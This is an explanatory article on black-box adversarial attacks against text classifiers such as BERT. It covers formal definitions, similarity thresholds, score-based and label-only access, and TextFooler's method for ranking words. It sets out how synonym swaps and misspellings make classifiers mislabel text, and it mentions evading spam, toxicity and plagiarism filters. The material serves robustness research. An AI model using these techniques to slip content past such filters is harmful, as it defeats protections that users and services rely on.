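# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers: The Formal Definition, Query Access and Similarity Thresholds

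## What is a black-box attack on a text classifier?

A black-box adversarial attack on a text classifier rewords a text until the classifier gives it a different label. The attacker can submit texts to the classifier and read its output, but cannot see its internal workings. The new wording has to stay close to the original, since it is easy to get a different label by submitting an unrelated text. Researchers mostly use these attacks to measure how easily a classifier goes wrong, though a spammer trying to get past a spam filter faces much the same problem.

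A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of categories. A spam filter has two categories, spam and not spam, and a sentiment classifier for film reviews has positive and negative. AG's News, a standard collection of news items for testing classifiers, has four: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The category the classifier assigns to a text is called the text's label.

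The classifier computes a confidence score for each category and chooses the category with the highest score as the label. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 100%. An article about the sale of a football club might get 55% for business, 40% for sports and 5% for the other two together, so its label is business. Suppose a rewording lowers business to 48% and raises sports to 47%. The label is still business, so an ordinary user would notice no change, but an attacker who can read the scores knows that changing one more word may be enough to switch the label to sports.

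A classifier can give a wrong label a high confidence score. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the software library of the same name, shows a sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

An adversarial text is a changed version of a text that the classifier under attack (the target model) labels differently from the original, but that still counts as close to it. The best-known example comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack. The target model was a WordLSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time, trained on one-sentence film reviews. The original review was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally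 estranged from reality." TextFooler changed it to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

Three of the twelve words differ between the two sentences. According to MIT News' *Hey Alexa sorry I fooled you*, the model classified the first sentence correctly and the second incorrectly. Since there are only two labels, its answer changed from negative to positive. Hardly any reader would take the second sentence for praise, but the sentences do differ slightly in meaning, because "contrived" is a common criticism of films and "engineered" is a milder and odder word.

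### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) set during training. The attacker can use these to compute gradients. A gradient tells, for each number in the input, how fast and in which direction the output would change if that number moved a little. This shows the attacker which parts of the input are worth changing. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) used gradients to choose which characters or words to replace.

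In a black-box attack on a text classifier, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) compares this attacker to a standard user of the system. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) gave the example of Perspective API, a Google service for detecting toxic messages. Anyone could send it text through a website, but outsiders could not examine the model, which ran on Google's servers. Gao and colleagues concluded that black-box attacks are generally more realistic than white-box attacks, in which the attacker can examine the model. This is hard to dispute for commercial services. Neither kind of attacker may alter the model or its training data.

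Without gradients, the attacker has to find the influential words by testing them. In one method that Gao and colleagues propose, the attacker replaces a single word with a placeholder for "unknown word", submits the text again, and records how far the score of the current label falls. Repeating this for every word ranks the words by influence. This is a crude substitute for the gradient, and it requires one submission (a query) per word.

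The method also requires the classifier to return scores, and researchers differ on whether an attack that uses them is "black-box". Jin and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who receives labels and confidence scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, call that grey-box access and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who gets only the final prediction, because widely used commercial language models often return generated text without probabilities. In the wider sense, both are black-box attacks, the first score-based and the second label-only. Anyone comparing two "black-box" results should check which sense is meant, because the attackers may have had very different information.

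### Why the definition for images does not carry over

Researchers borrowed the idea of an adversarial example for text, and the first formula for it, from image recognition. Gao and colleagues define an adversarial image as x′ = x + Δx, where the classifier gives x and x′ different labels and the size of Δx is below some small bound ε. Here x is the original image, represented as a list of pixel values, and Δx is the list of changes to them. Researchers measure the size of Δx in several ways, such as by the largest change to any one pixel or by the number of pixels that change.

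If the limit ε on how much each pixel can change is small enough, the altered image looks the same to a person as the original, so its correct label is also the same. For example, when brightness runs from 0 to 255 and no pixel changes by more than 2, a person sees no difference between the two images.

Words are discrete, so no word is a tiny step away from "contrived" in the way that one pixel value is from the next. A computer can store words as numbered dictionary entries, but entries 4,817 and 4,818 aren't similar words just because their numbers are close, and subtracting one number from the other gives nothing useful. Readers can also see every change of wording. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write that in language, "all changes are perceptible". They add that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's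 meaning, which a two-point change in a pixel cannot do to a photograph.

Alzantot and colleagues considered getting around the discreteness of text by converting words into lists of numbers and making small changes to those. They rejected this approach because it still assumes that nobody will notice if every word is replaced by a near neighbour, and the resulting sentences look odd. *SEP-Attack* (2026) deals with transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the text on their own models before trying it on the real target. It still gives the discreteness of text as a reason why the methods for images do not directly apply.

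In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ask what an adversarial example in text is if no change to a text can be indistinguishable. The usual answer is to require a measured degree of similarity instead. Kuleshov and colleagues had already generalized the image formula in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018). They replaced the size of Δx with any function that compares the two inputs and has to stay within a bound, which made the image formula a special case. In the image formula, ε is the maximum distance allowed between the two inputs, but most later papers on text use ε for the minimum similarity, which is called the similarity threshold.

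People cannot see a two-point change in a pixel. A similarity score, however, is the output of another program, so separate evidence is needed to show that a given score corresponds to what readers would accept as the same meaning.

### Word vectors, sentence encoders and cosine similarity

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first into the second. This works for misspellings but is close to useless for comparing meaning. Adding three letters to "I can recommend it" gives "I cannot recommend it", which reverses the meaning, while changing "contrived" to "engineered" replaces most of the word but keeps a similar meaning.

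Attacks on wording rely on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word (300 numbers in the models that Alzantot and colleagues attacked). A program learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. But words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can also appear in similar contexts. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, a version published by Mrkšić and colleagues in 2016 that moves synonyms together and antonyms apart.

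The result is useful but uneven. Kuleshov and colleagues list "yummy", "tasty" and "scrumptious" among the nearest neighbours of "delicious" in this space. For "bad" they list "rotten", but also "naughty" and "inclement", which is used mostly of weather. A word has the same vector in every sentence.

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into one vector. Kuleshov and colleagues used the crudest kind, which averages the word vectors. They noted that shuffling the words leaves the average unchanged, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. To keep the sentences well formed, they added a second check with a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. TextFooler and many later attacks use a neural network instead of an average, most often the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

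Once two texts are vectors, the common way to compare them is by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose an encoder gives only two numbers per text and places an original review at (4, 3) and a reworded version at (3, 4). The numerator is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each vector has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25. The cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

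An unrelated text at (−3, 4) has a similarity of 0 to the original at (4, 3), because the numerator is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0. The two vectors are at a right angle. The length of the vectors doesn't affect the similarity, so a text at (8, 6) has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original even though the two points are 5 units apart. The calculation is the same for a real encoder's vectors, which contain far more numbers.

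### From misspellings to TextFooler

DeepWordBug, an attack that Gao and colleagues published in January 2018, misspelled the words that most influenced a classifier's output. It swapped, replaced, dropped or added a letter, so "heart" might become "herat". A person overlooks the typo, but many classifiers at the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated anything missing from it as the same "unknown" word. A single typo could therefore hide the word that had determined the classification. Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 68% on average for a word-level network and by 48% for one that processes single characters.

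Attacks that swap in synonyms appeared the same year. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced between 10% and 30% of the words in spam emails, restaurant reviews and news articles. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the accuracy of one neural network fell from 95.3% to 24.0%. When they picked the replacements at random, the same network still scored 94.5%, which shows that the drop in accuracy comes from the search for the right words to swap rather than from swapping itself.

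Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of reworded texts, combines the most promising ones and repeats. It changed the classifier's label for 97% of the film reviews they tried, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. In one example, it changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and made a few similar swaps, and the classifier went from labeling the review negative with 78.0% confidence to labeling it positive with 59.8% confidence.

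TextFooler followed in 2019. It ranks words by their influence on the classifier's prediction and replaces them with synonyms one at a time, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to check the similarity of the sentences. On a sample of film reviews, it lowered the WordLSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1% and that of BERT, a much stronger language model from Google, from 86.0% to 11.5%. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, still listed TextFooler among the standard baselines.

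Later papers have reused Jin and colleagues' definition even more widely than their attack. It requires that the new text receive a different label and have a similarity to the original of at least ε. *TextDecepter* (2020) repeats this almost symbol for symbol, although its attacker sees no scores. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) uses the same two conditions with a preset ε. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, write τ for ε and add limits on the share of changed words and the number of queries. Some papers are looser. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such attacks, requires only that the new text remain "semantically similar". Jin and colleagues themselves borrowed their description of what the attacker knows, nearly word for word, from Alzantot and colleagues.

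Papers that share this formula can still set the attacker different tasks, mainly because they differ in what the attacker sees after each query and how similar the two texts must be. The attacker learns something from almost every query if the classifier returns confidence scores, but if it returns only a label, a query that leaves the label unchanged doesn't show whether the edit helped. Formento and colleagues note that label-only methods often need many queries. A similarity requirement can also make the attack harder. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity check from their attack on BERT, the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the attack needed an average of 131 queries per review instead of 166.

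## What conditions must an adversarial text meet?

Jin and colleagues write the two conditions of their definition as follows, for an original text X and a changed text X_adv:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X)  and  Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

F is the target model, F(X) is the label it gives the original text, and F(X_adv) is the label it gives the changed text. Sim is the similarity function, and ε is the similarity threshold. In TextFooler, Sim is the cosine similarity of the two texts' USE vectors.

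Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It correctly labels "The plot is dull and the acting is weak" negative. An attacker tries three rewordings, which change one, two and three words. The table gives made-up scores and similarities for each.

| Rewording | Negative | Positive | Similarity | Valid at ε = 0.80? | Valid at ε = 0.85? | Valid at ε = 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
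| The plot is dull and the acting is feeble. | 52% | 48% | 0.93 | no | no | no |
| The plot is flat and the acting is feeble. | 42% | 58% | 0.87 | yes | yes | no |
| The story is flat and the acting is feeble. | 19% | 81% | 0.82 | yes | no | no |

The one-word change is closest to the original, but the classifier still labels it negative, so it fails at every threshold. The two-word and three-word changes switch the label to positive. Both are valid at 0.80, only the two-word change is valid at 0.85, and neither is valid at 0.90. An attacker with only these three rewordings would therefore succeed at 0.80 and 0.85 but fail at 0.90 against the same classifier.

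### What the formula leaves open

Some of the looseness in Jin and colleagues' notation is harmless. They use 𝒳 first for a corpus of N sentences and then for the set of all texts the model can take as input. If 𝒳 meant only the corpus, F and Sim would apply only to those N sentences and not to X_adv, which is a new sentence, so the reader has to take 𝒳 as the set of all possible texts.

F also has two meanings. In the definition, F(X) is a label, but when Jin and colleagues describe the attack, they also write F(X_adv) for the model's confidence scores. The first condition makes sense only for labels. Almost any edit changes the scores slightly, so if F(X) were a list of scores, nearly every edit would meet the condition.

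A more important mismatch is that the definition compares the changed text with the original, while the pseudo-code compares each new candidate with the text as it stands after earlier replacements. The text's similarity to the original can therefore fall below ε over several replacements, even though each one passes the test. The paper's prose describes the same step as a comparison with the original, so following the prose would produce a different attack from following the pseudo-code.

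Jin and colleagues list three properties that an attack should preserve: people should still give the text the same label, it should still have the same meaning, and it should read naturally. The formula has a term only for similarity of meaning, and it uses a program's score in place of human judgement. It also doesn't require the model to have labelled the original text correctly.

### The true label and the predicted label

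Jin and colleagues' first condition compares two outputs of the same model and does not use the true label. A year earlier, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) had compared the model's output with y, the true label of the original text. It requires F(x_adv) = t, where t is any label other than y. The similarity must again be at least ε.

If the model labels the original correctly, F(X) and y are the same label, so the two definitions agree. They can disagree when the model mislabels the original. For example, suppose the model labels a negative review positive, and swapping in a synonym leaves that label unchanged. The new text is adversarial by Li and colleagues' definition because its label is wrong, but not by Jin and colleagues' definition, because the label has not changed. Even the unchanged review meets Li and colleagues' conditions, since it has a similarity of 1 to itself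 and already has the wrong label.

Now suppose that the synonym changes the model's prediction to negative, which is the correct label. Because the prediction has changed, the text meets Jin and colleagues' conditions and counts as a successful attack under the formula, even though the change corrected the model's mistake.

Such cases are common enough to affect results. BERT labelled 86.0% of the film reviews correctly before the TextFooler attack, so in a sample of 1,000 it would mislabel 140, and the two versions could disagree on those. The TextFooler pseudo-code in fact compares the new label with the true label, as Li and colleagues do.

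Later papers mostly settle the matter by assuming that the model classifies the original text correctly, so f(x) = y, where y is the true label. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* makes this assumption and requires f(x′) ≠ y. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on label-only attacks, makes the same assumption but compares the two predictions, f(x) and f(x′). Researchers can easily satisfy the assumption by dropping every text that the model misclassifies before the attack starts.

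*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's prediction for the changed input. Some use the original prediction h(x), some use the true label of the original input c(x), and others use the true label of the changed input c(x′). Only the comparison with c(x′) guarantees that the model is wrong about the changed input. The three definitions coincide if the model was right about the original and the change did not alter the true label, assumptions the paper calls "initial correctness" and "truth proximity".

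Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of zeros and ones rather than language, and showed that for simple classification rules the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. For example, a classifier that is never wrong has h(x′) = c(x′) on every input, so it has no adversarial examples under the definition that compares h(x′) with c(x′). It may still have many under Jin and colleagues' definition. It labels "I can recommend it" positive and "I cannot recommend it" negative, and if the similarity function scores that pair above ε, this correct change of label counts as a failure of the model.

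In research on text, the similarity threshold is meant to ensure truth proximity, that is, c(x′) = c(x). Checking c(x′) directly would require a person to read every changed text, which is presumably why most attacks compare the new label with h(x) or c(x) instead.

### Goals and constraints

A single similarity score only crudely describes what an attacker may do to a text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al.) sets more general conditions, using a goal function G and constraints C₁ to Cₙ. G(F, x_adv) is true if the model's output for the changed text is what the attacker wants. Each constraint Cᵢ(x, x_adv) compares the changed text with the original and is true if the change is acceptable. The attack starts from a correctly labelled text and succeeds if G and all the constraints are true.

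Jin and colleagues' definition is a special case, in which G is "the label has changed" and the only constraint is "the similarity is at least ε". The TextFooler attack also requires each replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original word and to have a word vector close enough to the original's. The attack therefore cannot produce some texts that meet the definition.

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four families: semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. For each family, they give an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates that type of constraint.

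Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" breaks a semantic constraint because it changes the meaning. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label, but not for every task. When a classifier distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but may change its correct label.

"Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" means the same as the original but breaks a grammatical constraint. Such a constraint matters to a student who wants a plagiarised paper to get past a plagiarism checker and still be grammatical.

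Overlap constraints limit how much the characters of the adversarial text may differ from those of the original. Morris and colleagues' example of a violation is "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", which a reader can still decipher with effort. A maximum number of character edits is useful when the attack allows misspellings.

In some settings, an adversarial text must not make readers suspect that somebody has altered it. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the original meaning but may raise suspicion, because Shakespeare never used "gonna", which Morris and colleagues date to 1806 at the earliest. A sentence that is unremarkable in a kindergartner's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. In other settings, suspicion doesn't matter. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that the uploader has altered it to get past a filter, and not mind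 as long as they can read it.

According to Morris and colleagues, attacks that swap synonyms aim to satisfy all four families of constraints. Attacks that misspell words do not aim to be grammatical, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences do not aim for a small edit distance. The automatic checks cover fewer families. *TextAttack*, also by Morris and colleagues, lists built-in constraints on edit distance, grammaticality and semantics, but none on suspicion. In its catalogue of published attacks, DeepWordBug's only constraint is a limit on character edits, and TextBugger's is a minimum USE similarity. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack limits the share of changed words and the distance between word vectors, and uses a language model to check that the wording is plausible. A text that counts as an adversarial example in one of these papers may therefore not count as one in another.

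### Untargeted and targeted goals

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. Morris and colleagues write the two goals as follows:

untargeted: arg max F(x) ≠ original class

targeted: arg max F(x) = target class

Here F returns the list of confidence scores, and "arg max" picks the category with the highest score. Writing it this way avoids the confusion between labels and scores in Jin and colleagues' notation.

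An untargeted attack on a business article in AG's News succeeds if the model labels the reworded article "world", "sports", or "science and technology". An attack that targets "sports" fails if the label becomes "world". TextBugger is untargeted, even though Li and colleagues' formula for its goal, F(x_adv) = t, resembles a targeted one. In their formula, t may be any wrong label, and TextBugger stops at the first one it reaches.

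With only two categories, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because there is only one other label to reach. One direction can still be much harder than the other. When Jin and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort news articles into real and fake, they found it easy to get a real article labelled fake and much harder to get a fake article labelled real. Someone spreading fake news needs the harder direction, but a success rate over all articles averages the two.

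### Three ways to state the search problem

The goal and the constraints determine which texts are valid, but they don't specify how to find one or which of several to prefer. Trying every possibility is impractical, since a twelve-word sentence with five options for each word has 5¹² versions, about 244 million. Researchers have stated the search problem in three main ways, and what counts as a better attack depends on which they choose.

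**Some attacks accept any text that passes.** TextFooler and TextBugger stop as soon as they find a text that switches the label and passes the similarity check. In the film-review example with ε at 0.80, the two-word and three-word changes would be equally good, and the result would depend on which the attack tried first. When several replacements for the same word switch the label, TextFooler keeps the one that gives the highest similarity, but it does not reconsider earlier words. Under this approach, an attack is better if it succeeds on more texts. Jin and colleagues also compare attacks by the share of words they change.

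**Minimise a loss.** A loss is a number that measures how far a candidate is from what the attacker wants. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping words. They look for the text x* with the lowest loss L(x*) in a set S(x) of texts that are similar in meaning to the original. Their loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 work on attacking neural networks:

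L(x*) = max{0, log F(x*)_y − max_{i≠y} log F(x*)_i}

F(x*)_y is the score of the correct label y, and the term after the minus sign is the logarithm of the highest score among the other labels. The model scored the article about the sale of a football club at 55% for business, the correct label, and 40% for sports, so the loss is log 0.55 − log 0.40, or about 0.32 in natural logarithms. The rewording that brought the scores to 48% and 47% lowers the loss to about 0.02. Once sports overtakes business, the loss is 0, however confident the model becomes in the wrong label. Moraffah and Liu acknowledge that they did not try to maximize that confidence.

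The algorithm replaces the strict similarity limit implied by S(x) with a penalty. It minimises L(x*) + λD, averaged over a distribution of candidate texts, where D measures how dissimilar a candidate is to the original and λ sets the weight of dissimilarity against the loss. D is 1 minus a BERTScore, which matches each word of the original with its closest counterpart in the candidate.

With a penalty of this kind, the text with the lowest total of loss and penalty need not be adversarial. The film-review example shows this if D is 1 minus the similarity in the table. The one-word change has a loss of log 0.52 − log 0.48, about 0.08, and the other two have a loss of 0. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.15 for the one-word change, 0.13 for the two-word change and 0.18 for the three-word change, so the two-word change has the lowest total. With λ = 2, the totals are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.36, so the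 one-word change has the lowest total, although the model still labels it correctly. The penalty also doesn't guarantee a minimum similarity.

Moraffah and Liu tried values of λ from 0 to 2 and found that as λ rose, the success rate fell and the similarity increased. They judge an attack by both measures. Against BERT on AG's News, their attack succeeded on 81.2% of texts with an average USE similarity of 0.72, while an earlier sentence-level attack that also used scores reached 75.2% and 0.56. With an average of 0.72, at least some of the successful texts must fall below a threshold of 0.80.

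**Maximise quality.** Guo and colleagues turn the similarity requirement into the thing to be optimised:

maximise Q(x′, x)  subject to  f(x′) ≠ f(x)  and  Qrs(x′) ≤ η

Q is the quality of the changed text, Qrs(x′) is the number of queries the attacker spent on it, and η is the query budget. There is no ε. Quality rises with fluency and similarity, and in practice it is a weighted sum of four measures. Reducing the share of changed words gets 50% of the weight, USE similarity 25%, avoiding new grammatical errors 15%, and a language model's estimate of how natural the text is 10%. Guo and colleagues chose these weights by testing how sensitive their results were to different values.

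In the film-review example, the two-word change would rank above the three-word change because it is more similar to the original and alters fewer words. If the attacker had no better text, it would also count as a success, even though it would not meet Jin and colleagues' definition with ε at 0.90.

Two attacks can have the same success rate and still produce very different texts. Guo and colleagues gave all the label-only attacks in their comparison the same method for making a first adversarial text, which each attack then tried to improve. Against BERT on film reviews, with a budget of 50 queries, every attack succeeded on 90.66% of the texts. But their own attack, LBA, changed 14.0% of the words on average, with a similarity of 0.85, while an older attack, HLA, changed 31.0%, with a similarity of 0.72.

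Averages like these cover only the texts on which an attack succeeded, so they can make a weak attack look better than it is. On AG's News with a budget of 100 queries, TextFooler's adversarial texts had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for LBA's, but TextFooler succeeded on only 16.1% of the texts and LBA on 78.0%. The texts a weak attack can change successfully within its budget are those that need only a small change, and these raise its average similarity. To compare quality fairly, Guo and colleagues leave out attacks whose success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others.

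### How to calculate the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial text. Many papers report the model's accuracy before and after the attack, and the rate follows from those two numbers:

attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of 1,000 reviews, BERT would label 860 correctly before the attack and 115 afterwards, so the attack would succeed on 745 of the 860, a success rate of 86.6%. Morris and colleagues report the same figure for TextFooler against BERT on this dataset.

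Other ways of counting give different results from the same experiment. Dividing the 745 successes by all 1,000 reviews gives 74.5%. Counting every review that BERT gets wrong after the attack gives 88.5%, but BERT made 140 of those 885 mistakes before the attack.

Jin and colleagues describe their success rate as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples, without making clear whether mistakes the classifier made before the attack count. Their published figures fit the formula above. On SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. The formula gives 95.8%, the rate they report, whereas counting all wrong predictions would give 96.5%.

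The formula works only if the attack skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose TextFooler also attacked the 140 reviews that BERT had misclassified and switched the label of every one. There are only two labels, so all 140 would become correct, and accuracy after the attack would be 25.5% instead of 11.5%. The formula would then give a success rate of 70.3%, although the attack had switched 140 more labels than before.

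## What may the attacker see, and how are confidence scores used?

Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who is "not aware of the model architecture, parameters, or training data" but who can submit texts and receive predictions with confidence scores. Using those scores throughout, their attack, TextFooler, changed BERT's label on 86.6% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The attack can't run against a service that returns only a label, so the 86.6% applies only to attackers with at least this much access.

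### Levels of access

The table shows what different attackers would receive for the news article about the sale of a football club.

| Access | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | The whole model, including all four scores and how each would respond to a small change in the input |
| All class probabilities | Business 55%, sports 40%, world 3%, science and technology 2% |
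| Top label with its score | Business 55% |
| Top label only | Business |
| No queries | Nothing |

When there are only two categories and the scores add up to 100%, an attacker who sees the top score can subtract to find the other. With four categories, an attacker who sees only "business 55%" can't tell whether sports is a close second.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) matched some of these levels to image services of the time. Clarifai's detector of unsafe pictures returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a few top categories, and these did not add up to one. Google Photos attached labels without scores. In targeted attacks on a single image classifier, the median number of queries was 11,550 when the attacker saw all probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and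 about 2.7 million with only the top label. The numbers would be different for text, but they show how many more queries an attacker can need when a service hides its scores.

An attacker who can't query the target has to prepare the text on other models. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone writing malware to get past a victim's scanner without being able to test it there first. The survey sorts attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker already has.

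Published attacks that use more access aren't always stronger. Suya and colleagues built an attack for services that reveal only the top few scores. It beat earlier attacks for that setting but did worse than attacks that use only the label. An attacker who sees scores can always ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the result probably reflects how little research there had been on partial scores.

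Comparisons between gradient-based and score-based attacks are similarly mixed. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) compared the score-based TextFooler with the gradient-based HotFlip when each changed one word per text. On short film reviews, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 49.9% under TextFooler and to 30.1% under HotFlip. HotFlip also lowered accuracy more on longer restaurant reviews, but TextFooler lowered it more on shorter ones. The two attacks choose their replacement words differently, so their different access to the model explains only part of the gap in results.

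A2T is another attack that uses gradients to rank words. In one test on BERT in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), it succeeded on 25.4% of texts, while TextFooler succeeded on 66.7%. In *WADBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on websites, the detector kept 63% to 84% accuracy under attack, but it had limited robustness against a version of A2T. *WADBERT* also warns that a high similarity score does not guarantee that a reworded web request is still valid or still does what its sender intended.

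### Which attackers count as "black-box"?

Researchers have used "black-box" for every row of the table except the top one. Ilyas and colleagues start from an attacker who sees the probabilities of all classes and treat anything less as a restriction on the black-box setting. *destroR* requires "only query access", a phrase that doesn't specify whether queries return scores, and lists TextFooler as an example. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* allows its attacker to query "the output labels (confidence scores)", treating the two as the same. Its attack needs the scores because it picks each replacement word by how far the probability of the correct label falls. *SEP-Attack* also applies "black-box" to attackers who prepare their texts without querying the target.

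Formento and colleagues use "black-box" only for attackers who see just the final prediction, and cite TextFooler as a grey-box attack. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use "black-box" for an attacker who sees probabilities, but note that others call this grey-box. Xu and colleagues use "grey-box" differently, for attacks that train a separate text generator with the target model's help and then no longer need the target. They call TextFooler black-box, but remark that a more realistic classifier might reveal only labels.

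The disagreement is partly about which services people have in mind. Moraffah and Liu call class probabilities the most common feedback in real applications and give Microsoft Azure's text classifier as an example. Formento and colleagues are thinking of commercial language models and consider such access unrealistic. Both can be right, since a dedicated classification service and a chat model are different products. The terms "score-based" and "label-only" avoid this disagreement because they describe what the attacker receives.

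### What a score adds to a label

The decision boundary is where the classifier's output changes from one label to another. With two categories, both scores are 50% there. The scores let an attacker tell whether an edit that failed to change the label still moved the text towards the boundary.

Suppose the classifier from the earlier example gives "The plot is dull and the acting is weak" a 95% score for negative. Replacing "weak" with "fragile" lowers the score to 90%, and replacing it with "feeble" lowers it to 52%. An attacker who sees only labels gets "negative" both times and has no reason to prefer either word, but one who sees scores keeps "feeble", because one more small change may flip the label to positive.

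Moraffah and Liu's experiments give an idea of how much confidence scores help an attacker. One of the attacks they tested, MAYA, rewrites whole sentences and has a version that uses scores and another that uses only labels. Against BERT, the score-based version succeeded on 75.2% of the AG's News texts and the label-only version on 71.3%. On IMDB, which contains full-length film reviews, the rates were 54.7% and 49.8%. The score-based version had a higher success rate for all three classifiers on all three datasets tested, by between 3.5 and 6.7 percentage points.

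These margins are modest, but MAYA uses the scores only to choose among rewrites it has already produced. Moraffah and Liu's own attack also uses them to decide what kind of rewrite to produce next, and it succeeded on 62.2% of the IMDB reviews. But it generates its sentences by a different method, so the scores may not account for the whole improvement.

People can also get closer to a label change over several attempts. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models paraphrased statements to mislead ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. In the successful human attacks, the classifier's confidence fell gradually over successive attempts. People took an average of 4.45 attempts to produce their largest change in the classifier's confidence, compared with 3.04 for the language models, but the human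 attacks reduced the classifier's performance more.

### How TextFooler ranks the words

TextFooler first finds out which words the classifier relies on by submitting the text once for each word, with only that word deleted. The importance I(w) of a word w depends on whether deleting it changes the label.

If the label stays at Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the label changes from Y to another label Ȳ:

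I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

F_Y(X) is the score of label Y for the original text, and X∖w is the text without w. The first formula measures how far the original label's score falls. The second adds how far the new label's score rises.

If deleting a word lowers the score for negative from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same and the importance is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If deleting it lowers the score to 0.40, the label changes to positive, and the importance also includes the rise in the score for positive, from 0.05 to 0.60. The importance is then 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. The table applies this to "The plot is dull and the acting is weak", again with made-up scores.

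| Deleted word | Negative | Positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 40% | 60% | 1.10 |
| dull | 60% | 40% | 0.35 |
| plot | 90% | 10% | 0.05 |
| acting | 96% | 4% | −0.01 |

The importance of "acting" is negative because the classifier becomes slightly more confident without it. TextFooler also scores "the", "is" and "and", but then removes them from the ranking because it leaves common words, known as stop words, unchanged to protect the grammar. Jin and colleagues take their stop words from two standard language-processing libraries, NLTK and spaCy, and give "the", "when" and "none" as examples.

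With two categories whose scores add up to 1, the extra term in the second formula doesn't change the ranking. It doubles the importance of every word whose deletion switches the label, but those words would rank first anyway, because a deletion that takes the original label's score below 50% lowers it more than one that leaves it above 50%.

With more than two categories, the extra term can change the order of the words. Suppose deleting "shareholders" from the football article lowers business from 55% to 45% and raises sports from 40% to 50%. The label changes, so the importance is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Deleting "sale" lowers business to 43% but raises sports only to 41%, so the label stays the same and the importance is 0.12. "Shareholders" therefore ranks first, even though deleting "sale" lowers the business score more.

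To calculate the 0.20, the attacker needs the score for sports before the deletion and the score for business after it. A service that returns only the top label and its score shows neither, so the attacker would have to adapt the ranking, for example by starting with the words whose deletion switches the label.

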